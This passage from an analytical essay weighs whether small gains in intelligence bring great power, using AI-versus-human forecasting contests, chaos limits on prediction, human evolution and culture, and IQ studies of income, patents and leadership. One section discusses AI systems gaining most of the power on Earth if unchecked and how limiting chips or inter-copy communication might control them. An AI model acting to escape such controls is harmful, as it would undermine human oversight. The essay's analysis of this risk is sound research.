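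The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, because two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart in about 94% of such contests. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, and the average scores were nearly equal.

The best individual people still outperform the best bots. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Bots do better when averaged with other good bots. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 alone, while the team of ten scored −1.25. Including weak bots cancels the benefit, as in summer, when a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

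Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. In summer 2025, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup results are weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and luck strongly affects who comes first.

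### From the general public to the superforecasters

Metaculus's Pros are all near the top of the human range, so contests with them can't show when AI entered that range. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, also has forecasts from the general public. Half of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

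In autumn 2024 the median public forecaster ranked second on the ForecastBench leaderboard, behind only the superforecasters. A year later the public had dropped to 22nd, as Metaculus notes in *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of its own and others' studies. GPT-4.5 then had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. The public ranked below GPT-4.5, so it trailed the superforecasters by more than 0.02. A difference of 0.02 is small on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who always gave 68% to what later happened would score about 0.10, and one who always gave it 72% about 0.08.

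By July 2026 AI had probably closed the rest of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on the market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events. The institute had earlier measured models improving by 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate a gap of 0.02 takes fifteen months to close, and the institute had projected parity for November 2026. The models reached it about four months early, so a linear extrapolation would have given good warning on this test.

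Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the result. The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison avoids both problems and still found almost no gap. Its Pros answer the same questions as the bots every season, and Metaculus combines their answers.

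A third objection is that the models may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, and people do it too, but a system that depends on prices may be much worse at questions that don't have a market price yet.

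If AI overtook the public between October 2024 and October 2025 and matched the superforecasters by July 2026, it crossed the upper half of the human range in 9 to 21 months. The lower half is harder to date. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was equal to a weak human forecaster, AI crossed the whole range in about three years and four months, in line with the two to six and a half years it took in mathematics. This is a rough estimate, and AI may not have quite finished crossing the range, since four Pros still beat every bot in the summer.

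### How errors grow

A program that matched the best human forecasters would gain little power from doing so if those forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), AI Impacts argued that chaos limits some predictions, no matter how intelligent the predictor is. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

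Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, that the starting measurements are off by 0.1 °C, and that the forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 °C. The error can double five times before that happens (0.1 × 2⁵ = 3.2), so the forecast is good for ten days. In general, a starting error of e gives a useful range, in days, of

T = 2 × log₂(3.2 ÷ e).

Halving the starting error adds two days to a forecast, however long it already was, so each extra day requires measurements about 1.4 (√2) times as precise. A twenty-day forecast needs a starting error of 0.003 °C, and a thirty-day forecast needs 0.0001 °C. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this because the smallest disturbances grow fastest, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks.

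In some systems, even the best possible forecasts are accurate only a short way ahead. If each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its position by five, an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to more than a centimetre in twelve bounces. No mind could predict the thirteenth bounce from any realistic measurement. In other systems, errors grow so slowly that astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

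Where chaos dominates, returns to precision diminish much as returns to computing power do in chess, where each tenfold increase went with a roughly constant gain in rating points. In the weather example, each tenfold increase in measurement precision extends the forecast by 6.6 days. A superintelligence that kept improving its instruments would forecast further ahead, but gain less and less for the same effort.

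### How far people are from the limit

Limits on how well events can be predicted matter in practice only for forecasters who are near those limits. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that chaos and missing data limit prediction, but sees no reason to think that people have come close to those limits. His best evidence is from Tetlock's tournaments, which asked about events such as missile launches and changes of government. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

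Superforecasters did as well at 300 days as ordinary participants did at 100, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chaos limited the ordinary participants' accuracy. If errors in political forecasting grew tenfold every hundred days, the superforecasters would have needed starting information a hundred times as precise. They had no secret sources and usually no special expertise in the subject. Some spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. They seem to have made better use of much the same information.

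Sotala expects AI to go further in the same direction. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. An AI could also investigate many sub-questions at once and share what it found, while human teammates have to read and write to one another. These are reasons to expect improvement, but the tournament results compare ordinary forecasters with the best ones, so they can't show how much better than the best forecasters an AI could be.

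Hurricane forecasting provides some evidence about the room for improvement in predicting a chaotic system that specialists have studied for decades. In the 2020s, the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts of a storm's path have been about as accurate as its two-day forecasts were in the 2000s. If errors double every two days, gaining a day means errors are about 29% smaller at any given range (1 − 1 ÷ √2). The older forecasts were therefore short of the limit, and better measurements, models and computers closed part of the gap. The extra day is also very valuable to a city that has to evacuate. But if the doubling time holds, each further day will require another 29% reduction in errors.

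### What a tie leaves open

A single season's results can't show whether two tied forecasters have both reached the ceiling or one is overtaking the other. The ceiling is probably close if the bots stay level with the Pros for several years while AI improves at everything else, and it is not close if the bots pull ahead. The bots gained one point from spring to summer 2026, which could easily be due to chance.

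A lead will also be hard to detect. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. To reduce it to one point, Metaculus would need some 1,300 questions (99 × 3.6²). The scoring adds to the difficulty. If an event has a 70% chance given all knowable information, a perfect forecaster answers 70% and expects a Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), while one who answers 60% expects 0.22. An error of ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, so scores bunch together near the top, just as chess ratings do because of draws.

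In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous writer Dominus examined 527 human and machine forecasters on ForecastBench. On the market questions, 442 of them did worse than the price they had been shown, and none beat it by more than chance could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Prices may already contain most of what anyone can know about such questions, which would leave little room for improvement. But beating a price is a demanding standard, and even a small edge can be valuable. A trader who finds bets with a 55% chance of winning at even odds, and stakes a tenth of the fund on each, will typically double the money in about 140 bets. Yudkowsky had this sort of steep return in mind, though it lasts only until the trader's bets move the price or rivals acquire the same forecasting system.

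On at least one subject, top human and AI forecasters have performed about equally well, and both fell far short of the best possible performance. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that both keep underestimating AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5%, and it solved one in September. Alexander cites a long list of similar misses, all in the same direction, which bad luck would be unlikely to produce. A better forecaster would have corrected for them.

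The contests also leave out conditional forecasts, such as what a rival will do if a company cuts its prices. These are the predictions that matter most for power, because plans depend on them. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about 2025, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one course of events actually happens. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

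Someone who wants power can also avoid many hard predictions by controlling events. A farmer with a greenhouse doesn't need to know next month's weather, and an army that can defend every road doesn't need to guess which one the enemy will take. A limit on prediction therefore doesn't limit power to the same degree, although building the greenhouse or raising the army takes resources as well as intelligence.

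## The step from apes to humans as evidence that small gains bring great power

The main historical argument for steep returns to intelligence is that a modest change in an ape's brain led to greenhouses, armies and everything else that gives people control over the rest of nature. Hardly anyone disputes the gain in power, but people disagree about whether the change in the brain was small and whether that change caused the gain.

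In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the Earth five million years ago. Predators had claws, prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species had ever won the contest outright. The ancestors of humans had soft fingers. Humans went on to tame fire, build airplanes and cure smallpox using intelligence, which Yudkowsky calls "one trick". A sensible observer five million years ago would have ruled out steel tools, because these animals couldn't melt metal and there were no steel blades to pick up. Changing DNA would have seemed even more absurd. Yudkowsky concludes that people are wrong to think an AI would be harmless without a robot body, since early humans also began with none of the tools they later used.

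This is a good reason not to judge a mind by the tools it starts with. But the essay compares the beginning of a five-million-year process with its end, so it can't show how much power a small increase in intelligence brings.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, starts from the same comparison. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's argument as being that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence would take their place. An online supplement to the book, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years, while chimpanzees have won none. Another supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), suggests that AI may need only "a little bit more scale" to match people, because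 human brains look broadly like chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger.

### How large the change was

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* puts the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size at about four, which is slightly high. An average human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres and an average chimpanzee's about 400, a ratio of 3.4. The encephalization quotient, which allows for body size, gives a ratio of three.

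Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between apes and humans lies in the brain's algorithms, so his 2013 argument does not depend on whether the ratio of brain sizes is three or four. He reasons that strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans that walked upright, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it much sooner. But the change is harder to call modest if it was mostly in the algorithms. Nobody has a measure of how much better human algorithms are than a chimpanzee's, so the ratio of brain sizes may greatly understate the change.

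Yudkowsky therefore measures the change by the time evolution needed. He counts 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If each gain had taken ten times as long as the last, the second step would have taken 32 million years. He anticipates the objection that these are just three fossils that happen to have names, and that the two steps may not have been equally large. He replies that brain size, throat shape, tools and campfires all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

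Brain volumes support him, because their growth did not slow down. Rough averages are 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus*, 900 for *Homo erectus* and 1,350 for people today. Each step added 450, but the second took little more than half as long, so absolute growth sped up. Percentage growth was steady, at about 24% per million years in the first step and 25% in the second.

But selection on the brain may also have become much stronger in the later period, because humans compete largely through their wits, whereas scorpions compete partly through armour. In that case, the same amount of time would contain far more selection, and each unit of selection might have produced smaller and smaller gains.

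Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring than average, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and it needs about

2 × ln(N) ÷ s

generations to do so, where N is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3% and half a million people, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. Suppose each improvement to the brain had been worth a tenth as much as the one before. The fourth would have had an advantage of 0.003%, a probability of success of 0.006%, and a spreading time of about 22 million years. Since brains did keep improving, the later mutations must still have been worth a good deal to their carriers.

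This is a sound argument about fitness, which is measured in offspring. But a trait can increase fitness without increasing power, as Yudkowsky recognises in the case of runaway sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverest. A slightly better liar can also have more children than others without making the species any better at controlling nature. An AI working on a problem in biology gains no such advantage from being slightly cleverer than its rivals.

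Yudkowsky's 2013 argument is also more cautious than his 2008 slogan about the steep slope from chimp to human. He argued mainly that returns had not diminished, and allowed that humans may be vastly smarter than chimpanzees because of a great deal of natural selection at a constant rate of return. Constant returns were enough for his argument because he expected AI systems to use their gains to improve AI.

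### A mutation that saves energy

Yudkowsky's other evidence is that brains grew although they are expensive. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves its algorithms, so that it can do the same thinking with 19%. Selection should favor spending the saved energy wherever it brings the most offspring, which may be in the brain, the immune system or anywhere else in the body. The result depends on how much the animal gains from extra thinking:

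| Benefit of extra thinking | Brain's share of energy after the mutation |
|---|---|
| None, because the animal already thinks well enough | 19% |
| Grows with the logarithm, so each doubling of thought adds the same benefit | 20% |
| Grows with the square root, so four times the thought brings twice the benefit | about 21% |

(The figures assume that energy stays equally valuable to the rest of the body.)

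The case in which the brain's share rises is an example of the Jevons paradox, the finding that people may spend more on lighting in total when lamps become more efficient. Human ancestors' brains grew as their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms increased the extra offspring gained from one more unit of brain tissue, and that the benefits of extra thinking weren't falling sharply.

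However, a brain can grow in this way even if returns to thinking are diminishing. Under the square-root rule, each further unit of thought brings less benefit than the one before, yet the brain takes a larger share. The growth of the human brain is good evidence against very rapidly diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that a little more thought brought a disproportionate benefit.

The inference also assumes that food did not become easier to get. A reader's comment on the economist DeLong's *Anthology Intelligence* quotes a 2021 study in *Science* which found that humans support their large energy budgets mainly by acquiring more energy, not by using less. With more food, a species can support a larger brain even if its algorithms are no better. More food can't be the whole explanation, because the brain's share of the body's energy also rose, from roughly a tenth in other apes. But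 the finding does imply that the brain's growth came partly from hunting, gathering and cooking, which people learned from one another.

There are signs that the returns on size eventually levelled off. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have today, and some people now have unusually large heads without having endangered their mothers at birth. Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in the recent past. He leaves open whether this was because more brain tissue added little intelligence or because more intelligence added few children. (John von Neumann, his usual example of the most intelligent human, had one child.)

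### Bigger brains that brought no power

Bostrom says that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people spectacular power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Davis (2014) objects that the much larger increase before it had no such effect. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly a thousand times the size of a mouse's, but chimpanzees don't rule over mice. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have the same relation to people as people have to mice, and Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse.

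Smaller gaps support the same conclusion. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a muskrat's brain is about eight times the size of a mouse's, a larger ratio than the one between humans and chimpanzees. This is partly because larger bodies come with larger brains, but bottlenose dolphins have brains 5.3 times the size expected for their weight. That ratio is ten times the figure for oxen and about 70% of the human figure, yet dolphins have no technology.

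If power rose steeply with intelligence everywhere, some earlier increases in intelligence should have produced at least a minor form of human-like dominance. The evidence better fits a threshold, where a larger brain adds little power until some combination of abilities is in place and a great deal afterwards. On that view, power rose unusually steeply between apes and humans, and the implications for AI depend on whether there are more thresholds ahead.

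MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that AI could differ from people by far more than elephants differ from mice. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A group of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people, with no other advantage, could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had objected that running faster only saves time, and MIRI answers that saving time is the advantage that worries Bostrom.

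A lead of that size would matter a great deal, though the scientists would still have to wait for experiments, as MIRI concedes. But a millionfold increase in speed is an enormous gain, so the reply defends the conclusion that AI could dominate people, but not the claim that a small gain in intelligence would be enough.

### Language and accumulated culture

Many people who study human evolution think that culture explains much of the difference between humans and other apes. Stewart-Williams points out in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that the height of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago was using twigs to get termites out of their mounds, and that it still is today. In the same period, people went from stone tools to spacecraft.

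The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success*. As DeLong summarises it, humans are not much smarter than other apes, but they mature much more slowly, which gives them time to learn a huge amount of what others already know. They depend on that knowledge even to digest their food, because their stomachs and colons are too small for a raw diet and they have to learn how to make a fire for cooking.

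Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They were as intelligent as anyone else there, but they did not know all the steps that make nardoo safe to eat, and both died.

Experiments also support this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others. When an adult demonstrated how to get a reward out of a tube, most of the children copied the method, but most of the apes did not.

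Henrich takes this as evidence that people start out with a special talent for learning from others, and that most of their other advantages come later, from what they learn. The experiment is limited because the demonstrators were human, the children had already spent two years among people who taught them things, and toddlers' brains are far from fully developed. Human adults would beat adult chimpanzees on nearly all of the tests, but no ethical experiment could show how much of that lead would remain without culture. One case raised in the discussion under *How Smart Are Humans?* is Genie, a girl who grew up in isolation until she was 13 and never fully learned a language. She had also been severely abused, so her difficulties can't be put down to the lack of language alone.

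The timing of human dominance is stronger evidence for culture. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Farnam Street, writes that early humans appeared about 2.5 million years ago and for countless generations did not stand out from other animals. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so our species spent about 96% of its history foraging. The population has grown from perhaps five million when farming began to more than eight billion now, a roughly 1,600-fold increase. Human brains did not grow in that time, so larger brains can't explain the increase.

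Yudkowsky mentions evidence that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but he thinks much of that change may involve traits like the ability to digest milk and wheat. Early humans also already stood out from other animals. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant notes that Stone Age people spread across the whole planet, which chimpanzees never came close to doing. Many large animals also died out in Australia and the Americas after people arrived, though the climate may have contributed. Another participant replies that people settled in cold places by making stone tools, clothing and fire, which are also skills that each generation learned from the last.

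The brain still matters, since a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn to read. But the credit can't be divided between brains and culture, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share due to its length and a share due to its width. Brains and culture may also have produced each other. An orangutan researcher writing in Scientific American argues that the intelligent animals are generally the ones that learn from one another, and that culture promotes intelligence.

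Even so, the cultural explanation seriously weakens the argument for steep returns. A small change in the brain may have made culture possible, but humans gained their power over thousands of generations, through the work of billions of people. This is a problem for the Nobel comparison, because a person with a modern brain who lived 50,000 years ago could not have done prize-winning chemistry either.

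### Whether such a gain can happen again

Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the two largest differences between humans and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one. Humans have language that can express abstract ideas, and they build on their ancestors' inventions. No later mind can repeat those steps. Going from no theory of evolution to modern biology, for example, was a bigger leap than any refinement of biology is likely to be. Vinding also quotes Hanson's reply to people who expect future machines to be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything, whereas people can reason about minds more capable than their own.

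*How Smart Are Humans?* considers what would follow for AI if people were only 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates and owed the rest of their lead to language. The gap between humans and monkeys would then give no reason to expect a similar gap between AI and humans, and the future might hold "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

Yudkowsky had described this argument in 2013, along with several replies. One is that communication alone would not be enough, because chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra even after a million years. Another is that people may have only just begun to share what they know. If humans could copy complete skills into one another, or make thousands of telepathic Einsteins, today's speech and writing might look like 1% of what is possible.

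He then suggests that the other side could reply that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. To illustrate, suppose each person works out one unit of knowledge and can also use a share c of what everybody else works out. In a population of N, each person then has 1 + c × (N − 1) units.

| Population | Share passed on | Knowledge available to each |
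|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

In this model, a thousand people who share 1% of their knowledge end up knowing far more than a hundred million who share nothing. But even if the thousand shared everything, they would know far less than a hundred million who share 1%. Going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the larger population's knowledge by a million, while going from 1% to full sharing multiplies it by only another hundred. The model therefore implies that a few AIs with perfect communication would be no match for humanity, while a hundred million of them would be far ahead.

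Yudkowsky's best reply is that if speech or writing had already brought most of the benefit of sharing knowledge, it is hard to see why the printing press and the industrial revolution led to such large further gains. He also says that every invention is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions keep coming. He accepts that humans have crossed some thresholds but doubts that such a young species is 99% of the way over any of them, rather than 10% or 0.03%. He doubts even more that every important threshold lies in the past. A machine might be able to rewrite its own algorithms and extend itself onto new hardware, which people can't do with their brains.

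Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to abstract thought. He rejects a theorem imagined in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, which says that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable and so has nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky objects that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He argues that they could simulate a better mathematician by following instructions on an endless paper tape, but they still wouldn't understand the subject.

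These replies make it unreasonable to assume that the large gains are over, but they don't show that the next one will come from a small increase in intelligence. Printing is an awkward example of such a gain, because it transformed Europe without any change in European brains. Yudkowsky also concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains, so we can't tell from the history of apes and humans whether another threshold lies ahead.

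### A mind that starts with human culture

Language models learn from the written record, so they begin with much of what people took thousands of generations to work out. This undermines the comparison with chimpanzees, because humans have an accumulated culture that chimpanzees mostly lack, while people and AI systems can draw on the same libraries. An AI slightly more intelligent than its developers would therefore be like a very clever person among educated people, unless it had some other advantage.

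If people owe their power to passing on knowledge, AI systems might well gain even more power, because they are very good at passing it on. Raising a human adult takes about twenty years, as AI Frontiers notes, while a company can copy a trained model almost at once. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* raises this as the main objection to the post and adds that merging two minds would probably also be far easier for machines. On this view, humans have barely enough intelligence to dominate the planet, since a slightly less capable ancestor would otherwise have done it earlier.

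The post's author agrees that AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth if left unchecked, but thinks the source of their advantage affects how people could control them. If that advantage comes from numbers, speed and communication, developers can limit the supply of chips and stop copies from talking freely to one another. The commenter doubts that these limits would help much, since a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of people would be about as hard to oversee as a single brilliant AI.

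The written record also leaves out much of what people know. People learn skills like preparing nardoo or getting a delicate experiment to work directly from one another, and an AI may have to learn them slowly from people or by trial and error. People can also learn from AI. Professional Go players studied AlphaGo's games and adopted some of its moves, so an AI's discoveries can make its human rivals stronger, unless its owner keeps the discoveries secret.

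## What higher intelligence brings people in income, science and leadership

Culture complicates comparisons between species, but people in the same town share a culture and can still differ in intelligence. If small gains in intelligence bring disproportionate power, the most intelligent people should hold far more than their share of money, discoveries and high office. Psychologists and economists have followed large groups of people from a test in youth to middle age, so there is plenty of data for checking this part of the steep-returns claim.

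### Income and wealth

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, used a survey that follows a large group of American baby boomers. After he allowed for other factors, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. At that rate, a person with an IQ of 145, a score that about one person in 740 exceeds, would earn $10,500 to $27,700 a year more than an average person, which is a good raise but not a fortune. *Smart and rich?*, a Macmillan textbook figure based on his 7,403 participants, gives a correlation of 0.30 between IQ score and income (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so scores account for about 9% of the variation in income.

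Zagorsky found that higher intelligence brought no advantage in wealth. Ohio State University (2007) reported that people of below-average intelligence were about as wealthy as higher scorers in similar circumstances. That comparison may hide part of the effect, since intelligence could make people richer by helping them get a better education or job. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship*, a 2023 study of childhood ability and adult finances, found that savings rose exponentially with ability, as we would expect if returns to intelligence were steep. But the effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for income.

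The largest test of how life outcomes vary with intelligence is by Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They combined four studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and compared ability in youth with later success in work, education, health and social life. Most of the relationships were either close to zero or roughly a straight line. Straight lines explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation on average, and allowing for curves added only about 0.1%. They found no score above which more intelligence stopped helping or became harmful.

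A straight line means that going from an IQ of 130 to 140 brings as much as going from 100 to 110. This contradicts the popular idea that IQ stops mattering above 120, but it doesn't support steep returns either. IQ scores are based on ranks, so a line that is straight in IQ might curve on another scale. The study also provides little evidence about genius, because only about 65 of 48,558 ordinary people should score above 145.

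### The highest earners

Researchers in the Nordic countries have test scores for most of the men in a generation because of military conscription. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later pay. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average, or an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that people with extraordinary wages are no "more deserving" than those who earn half as much.

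*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the opposite in Finland and Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. Average ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners, and the top 1% scored a standard deviation above men with median earnings. In an earlier draft on Finland alone, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) suggested that Sweden might look different because future top earners there made less effort on the test, or because Swedish records separated wages from investment income differently, but he called the difference a mystery.

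*IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, linked this result to its author's view that the best performers in almost any field are extremely smart. In the Finnish data, however, the average man in the top 1% of earners scored only at the 80th percentile, so one man in five scored higher.

Moreover, these comparisons measure how clever the rich are, while the steep-returns claim is about how rich or powerful clever people become. Suppose that earnings and ability both follow bell curves and have Zagorsky's correlation of 0.3. The top 1% of earners would then average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in earnings but only 0.8 (0.3 × 2.67) above it in ability, an IQ of 112. Average earnings in this model still rise with ability at every level. The highest earners are only moderately clever because luck, effort and family also helped them,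 and because there are far more moderately clever people than geniuses. Terviö looked at average earnings by test score and found that they rose at every level, and somewhat faster near the top, which is evidence for mildly steep returns in money.

Pay is also a poor measure of what someone contributes. Böhm, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that finance wages rose sharply over several decades, but talent in Swedish finance did not improve, even at the top.

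### Patents and doctorates

Researchers have found larger differences in science. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the 1970s, follows Americans who scored in the top 1% in mathematics at about age 13. In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) tracked 1,243 boys and 732 girls for twenty years and found that differences within that 1% still mattered. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that the top quarter of the group was much more likely than the bottom quarter to earn doctorates and patents, and that findings were similar among people with the same level of education from comparable universities.

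By middle age the participants had 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, according to Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015). (The blogger had joined the study at the age of 11.)

*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed an even more selective group, 259 people with childhood IQs of at least 160, to age 40. By then 37% had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population, and 9% held patents, compared with about 1%. Yet only 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university, hardly more than in the much larger top 1%. The top 1% group had about ten more years to get tenure, and the two studies may define research-intensive universities differently, but if returns were steep, we would expect a larger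 gap.

Terviö cites a similar result from Finland, where about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. So intelligence seems to bring much more in invention than in pay. Part of the contrast comes from the way people count. A patent is a rare achievement, and a weak, perfectly straight relationship can produce large ratios in rare achievements. The table uses the same correlation of 0.3 for both columns:

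| IQ | Typical standing among all people | Chance of being in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50th percentile | 0.7% |
| 115 | 62nd percentile | 1.7% |
| 130 | 73rd percentile | 3.5% |
| 145 | 82nd percentile | 6.7% |
| 160 | 88th percentile | 12% |

Typical standing rises slowly with IQ, but a person with an IQ of 160 is sixteen times as likely as an average person to reach the top 1%. Even the ablest people in the table usually don't reach the top 1%. The 12% in the last row is not far from the 9% of Makel's group who held patents, so the patent figures are compatible with constant returns.

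Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little evidence that intelligence stops mattering for creativity above some level, and noted that several of the studies supporting this idea were small. They also cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.19 between intelligence and creative achievement in science, though most of that research relied on people's own reports of their achievements.

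The other reason for the contrast is that inventors keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovating companies capture about 2% of the benefit of their innovations, and the rest goes mostly to customers. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites an estimate that about a hundred scientists saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the chlorination of water. If someone else would have made the same discovery five years later, the scientist deserves credit only for the lives saved in those five years. Even so, the discoveries were enormously valuable, but they gave the scientists hardly any power over the people they saved. An AI that made equally valuable discoveries might gain just as little, unless it or its owner could keep them secret or charge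 for them.

### Small leads and large prizes

Some rewards depend only on who comes first. Suppose two laboratories compete for a series of patents. One needs 100 days on average and the other 102, and each laboratory's time varies from project to project with a standard deviation of one day. The faster laboratory is only about 2% faster, but it wins 92% of the races, almost twelve patents for each one its rival gets. The public gains much less, because it gets each invention only about two days earlier.

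If the times vary by ten days instead of one, the faster laboratory's advantage nearly disappears, and it wins only 56% of the patents. Winner-take-all contests exaggerate the effect of whatever decides them, whether ability or luck. This could help explain the Swedish plateau. Keuschnigg and his colleagues expected a plateau because early success brings further success, so a lucky person can overtake a cleverer one. When it announced the study, the University of Amsterdam (2023) also mentioned luck and social background, and noted that the data covered only men, one country and cognitive skills.

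Elections, wars and some technology markets have winners of this kind, so a small lead in these contests can bring great power. But winning depends on ability relative to rivals, so adding ten IQ points to everybody would not change who wins. A slightly better AI would win most of its contests only if luck played a small part in them and its rivals could not obtain an equally good system.

### Leaders and followers

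Money and patents are indirect measures of power, so studies of leaders should be more relevant. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) reports how subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated 379 middle managers from thirty countries, 171 of whom had taken a twelve-minute intelligence test. Ratings of good leadership rose steeply with IQ, peaked at about 120 and then fell.

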